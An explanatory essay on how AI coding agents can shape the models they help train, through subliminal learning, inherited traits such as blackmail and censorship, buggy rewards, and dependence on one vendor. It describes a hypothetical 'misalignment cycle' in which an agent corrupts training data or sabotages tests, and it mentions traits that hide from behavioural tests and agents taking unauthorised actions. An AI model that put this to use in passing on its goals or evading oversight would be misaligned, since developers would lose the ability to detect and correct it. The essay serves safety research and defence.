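Filtering is not a reliable defence, because traits don't always show in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as an identical copy of the teacher, without the system prompt, and trains only on the remaining answers. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

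*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the same procedure with a control student, which trains on numbers from a teacher that wasn't given the owl instruction. This separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of training on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Subliminal learning also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning, which is much closer to what a coding agent produces.

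Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect requires low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found strong transfer without LoRA in students trained on 500,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. With only 25,800 lists, a student that could change all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest possible add-on. Results like these had led others to conclude that the effect needs LoRA. A frontier company can easily generate 500,000 lists, so it can't rely on training all the weights for protection.

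A model can also pass on a preference without writing any of the data. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, the teacher only helps choose from existing examples. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, and receives the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the probability the teacher gives an answer and s is an instruction such as "You really love owls." The score is high when the instruction makes the teacher lean further towards the preferred answer. Students trained on high-scoring examples often acquired the liking for owls. The researchers selected the examples for exactly this purpose, so the result does not show that an ordinary quality filter would do the same. But a reviewer who read the selected examples one at a time could approve every one and still miss the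 effect of choosing them together.

A fondness for owls is harmless. Feng and colleagues say it is not yet known which more complex behaviours can pass this way, but there are early signs that some can. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a tendency to accept harmful requests from data that contains no harmful requests and no refusals.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents. The researchers filtered the records of an unsafe teacher's work, but student models trained on the remaining records still acquired unsafe behaviour. Those records differed from an ordinary model's in ways the filter had not targeted. The teacher's plans averaged about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the ordinary model, and it made about one tool call where the ordinary model made three or four. Its visible actions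 were also less consequential, so a reviewer looking for dangerous actions might have preferred its records.

### Why a shared base model matters

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The owl instruction shifts those numbers in a fairly consistent direction:

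v = average over prompts x of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

where h is the model's activations. The shift makes the model talk about owls more often. Because of how that particular model's weights happen to be arranged, it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes.

A student with the same weights can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it talk about owls more often. In a model with different weights, the same pattern of numbers has no particular connection with owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Transfer between different base models sometimes happens, but Feng and colleagues found it weak.

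A company is therefore more exposed when it uses its own agent than when it uses a rival's. It might have its current agent write training data for another version of the same base model, as in the experiments. The risk should be lower when the company pre-trains its next model from scratch, because the new weights start from different values. A team that uses a rival's agent normally has a different base model, unless it started from weights the rival released. Cursor's Composer 2 began as a Moonshot model, so it would be more exposed to data from Moonshot's other versions of that model than to data from Claude.

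A shared base model also makes one defence possible. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes from training on several datasets generated by the same teacher. The skills in the datasets vary, but a hidden trait should push the weights in the same direction each time. They recovered animal preferences this way without knowing what to look for, then suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. The method would be more useful to a frontier company if it also worked for complicated traits.

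### Traits that pass between different models

A shared base model matters less when the data are ordinary answers instead of numbers. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports this in Gemini, where most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two of Gemini 3 Flash's bad habits to the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. Flash doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the pre-trained Flash model on answers to 10,000 prompts and varied only which model wrote the answers. Both habits appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with answers from the two models that had written the original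 dataset. Flash and Pro started from different weights, which is evidence against subliminal learning.

About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and removing those prompts left the date confusion almost unchanged. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with the original dataset's answers eliminated the confusion. Google DeepMind has not established why. One possibility is that when the prompts are removed, milder signs of the same behaviour in the remaining answers are enough to cause the confusion.

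Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern between models from different companies:

| | Blackmail in a contrived test | Denial of documented facts on topics China censors |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Google's Gemma 4: about 100% | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B: about 44% |
| Student before training | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super: about 5% | Meta's Llama 3.2 3B: about 1% |
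| Student after training | 26% | Over 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26% | About 35% |
| After using better answers | 9% | About 5% |

In the blackmail case, providing better answers meant rewriting the role-play examples. In the censorship case, Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers. Only four of the original 20,000 training examples had touched on sensitive Chinese topics, so the student must have picked up the tendency to censor mostly from answers on other topics.

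Traits do not always transfer, though. Blackmail did not pass from Gemma to a Qwen model, and these experiments used teachers that showed the traits unusually strongly. Still, if a coding agent that writes training examples has a bad habit, the team using it should probably get some of the answers from another source as well as deleting the obviously bad ones.

### Bugs in filters and rewards

These experiments all used a model to write or select training data. An agent that writes only the training code can also change the model being trained, most likely by mistake.

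Suppose a data filter should discard 2% of all pages, but a bug makes it discard 30% of the pages that contain source code. If these make up a tenth of all pages, the total discarded rises from 2% to 4.8%, which an engineer could easily mistake for normal variation. But their share of the remaining pages falls from 10% to about 7.4%, and the finished model may be slightly worse at programming.

A bug in a reward function can do more damage because it can teach the model something new. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. Three reach the right answer, two list a dozen guesses that include it, and three are wrong. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, training encourages attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. A correct grader gives 1 to the three good attempts and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.375, so each list of guesses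 scores 0.375 below average. A buggy grader gives 1 to any answer that contains the right number. The average rises to 0.625, each list of guesses scores 0.375 above it, and training encourages the model to list guesses.

A model trained on a faulty reward keeps what it learned even after engineers fix the code, until someone trains it again. A fault in a website, by contrast, is gone as soon as engineers release the repaired version.

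Errors in training material can persist through most of a training run despite human checks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes a model called Faraday, which was trained to reproduce figures from scientific papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro prepared the tasks and people inspected every one, but 17% had faulty captions that the team corrected only for the last 24 of 659 training steps. Faraday still performed well, so the faulty captions probably did limited harm.

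Companies increasingly use agents to look for such mistakes. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them if it had read every change. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of the total.

The proportion could well be lower for training code. The bugs in Anthropic's analysis had caused incidents that people noticed, whereas a biased filter may never cause one. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the author. A team could reduce this problem by having another vendor's agent review its filters and reward functions, if the team is willing to send them to a competitor.

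People may not catch what the automated reviewer misses. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo and colleagues quote in a footnote, Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" and may rely on models for work that affects the integrity of evaluations. Anthropic was describing a risk and gave no figure there for how often it happens. The admission is still significant because an evaluation is one of the few ways to discover that a filter or reward function has gone wrong.

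### Deliberate tampering

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could use a compiler to hide a malicious change where no reader of the code would find it. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

An attacker first alters a compiler's code so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's code would see this, so the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a new compiler. The attacker builds the compiler from this code once and then restores the original code, but every compiler built with the altered one still contains both alterations.

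Pistillo and colleagues use the term "misalignment cycle" for a similar danger in AI development that involves no human attacker. An agent whose goals differ from its developer's helps to build the next model. It corrupts the training data or the rewards so that the new model has similar goals, or sabotages the tests that would reveal them. The developer then gives the new model the same job. The potential harm grows because each generation is more capable than the one before.

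The parallel with Thompson's compiler is only partial. A compromised compiler inserts its malicious code the same way every time, whereas an agent would have to find the right part of the training system, get a harmful change past review, and predict how the change would affect a model that does not exist yet. However, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence for compilers, which compares a compiler's output with output produced using a second, independent compiler. Developers have no equivalent for finished models, because two training runs can produce different weights even when neither has been tampered with.

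Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait can survive several generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it write number lists, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, and repeated the process through the tenth generation. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. In another chain, the trait did not carry over because the first model wrote mostly words, which a filter removed.

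In these experiments the trait faded instead of growing stronger, even under favourable conditions. Every generation started from the same base model, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three surviving chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. However, the experiments included no attempt to preserve the trait. An agent could prevent the decay by deliberately renewing the trait in each generation, as Thompson's second alteration does.

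Vo and colleagues also found that when they removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but measurements of their activations still showed the trait. A company that tested only behaviour, without those instructions, would have concluded that the trait was gone. Pistillo and colleagues report a related failure, in which standard alignment tests did not distinguish Anthropic's production models from models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

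Researchers have shown that traits can pass through filtered data and that tests can miss them. Agents have also taken unauthorised actions inside AI companies. Nobody has publicly documented an agent deliberately passing its own goals to a successor, and Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle illustrative. The fear that this could happen is reasonable, but an agent would need to combine several abilities that researchers have so far seen only separately, if at all.

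A vendor could also, in principle, sabotage competitors by making its agent write slightly worse code for them, and a small loss of quality would be hard to prove. But if customers discovered it, the vendor would lose far more than one rival's business. The reports of rivals' tools being used at Google and Meta include no allegation of such sabotage.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a test that would help against both accidents and tampering. A company would plant flaws in agents' work, such as a code change containing a hidden way in, and count how many got past both automated monitors and people. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Outside testers have tried this on the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no public results for the human reviewers.

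### A model trained to work through Codex

Unlike most finished models, Faraday still needs the agent that helped build it. The start-up Inherent made it from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and trained it to plan experiments and hand much of the coding to Codex, as a human researcher might. Such a model could adapt so closely to one agent's strengths and mistakes that it would work badly with any other.

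Inherent tested this by changing the model inside Codex, which ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini for most of Faraday's training. The researchers took the last version of Faraday that had trained only with GPT-5.4 mini and gave it tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Without retraining, Faraday scored higher when Codex ran on the stronger GPT-5.5, so any habits it had learned from working with the weaker agent did not prevent it from benefiting from a better one.

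This is encouraging for a developer who expects agents to improve. It is less informative for one who fears losing a vendor, because both models came from OpenAI and ran in the same harness. Replacing Codex with Claude Code would be a harder test, since Claude Code might respond differently to the same instructions.

Taking the agent away during training had a much larger effect. Falck and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to do the work without Codex. It did consistently worse than Faraday had at the same stage, even with twice as long for each task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps. They suggest that having to do its own coding lowers the best performance a model can reach.

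Faraday may also have inherited preferences from the models that graded it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the marking criteria and Codex applied them. The researchers compared this judge with human experts on tasks where it had disagreed with a simpler AI judge. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, though the experts also differed among themselves, with agreement of only 0.30 between two of them. Two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66, so Faraday was learning from much more consistent preferences than human experts would have given it.

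One of those preferences may have favoured Codex. When the judge, which was itself Codex, divided credit among the steps of an attempt, it gave more to those in which Faraday delegated work to Codex. Falck and colleagues think this reflects the importance of delegating well, which is plausible given how badly training went without Codex. But the judge could have been biased towards its own kind of work. Repeating the scoring with another vendor's model would help to tell these explanations apart.

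Faraday did more than copy Codex's approach. In one task, Codex tried to make a failing experiment work by setting up a neural network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network.

### Whether a team can still maintain the code

A team that loses access to a coding agent keeps the code the agent wrote, but someone still has to be able to change that code. Many of Anthropic's staff now rate Claude's code about as good as human code. But when Falck and colleagues showed the Faraday agent's reproductions of published papers to the papers' authors, the feedback included a complaint about "unnecessarily convoluted code".

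Even clear code takes time to read. An engineer who merges 8,000 lines a week and reads 300 lines an hour would need almost 27 hours to read them all, two-thirds of a 40-hour week. An engineer who once wrote 1,000 lines a week learned how they worked by writing them. As output grows, engineers will probably understand a smaller share of their own system, even if the quality of each line stays the same.

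Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Better models probably account for most of the increase. But another copy of Claude judged success partly by whether the user had needed to make corrections, so the rate could also rise if users no longer understood the work well enough to spot mistakes.

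An agent can be very useful when a system is hard to understand. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. A team that lost its agent during such an incident might still fix the problem, but its training jobs could be down for days.

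People also learn a system by helping each other with it. One Anthropic employee said that small requests for help used to create "a little mutual awareness" between colleagues, which is lost when people ask Claude instead, though asking Claude is faster. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are two people's impressions, but they fit OpenAI's report that its researchers now bring fewer problems to the internal support channel. Fewer people will be able to repair a training system without an agent if fewer of them explain it to each other.

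A team that builds a model with one vendor's agent does not necessarily become dependent on that vendor. A different agent can read the same files, and may understand them faster than a new employee would. But it can't recover unrecorded reasons for decisions, such as why a filter keeps a particular kind of page. A company could measure its dependence by planting a harmless fault in a copy of its training system and comparing how long its engineers take to fix it with their usual agent, with another vendor's, and with none.
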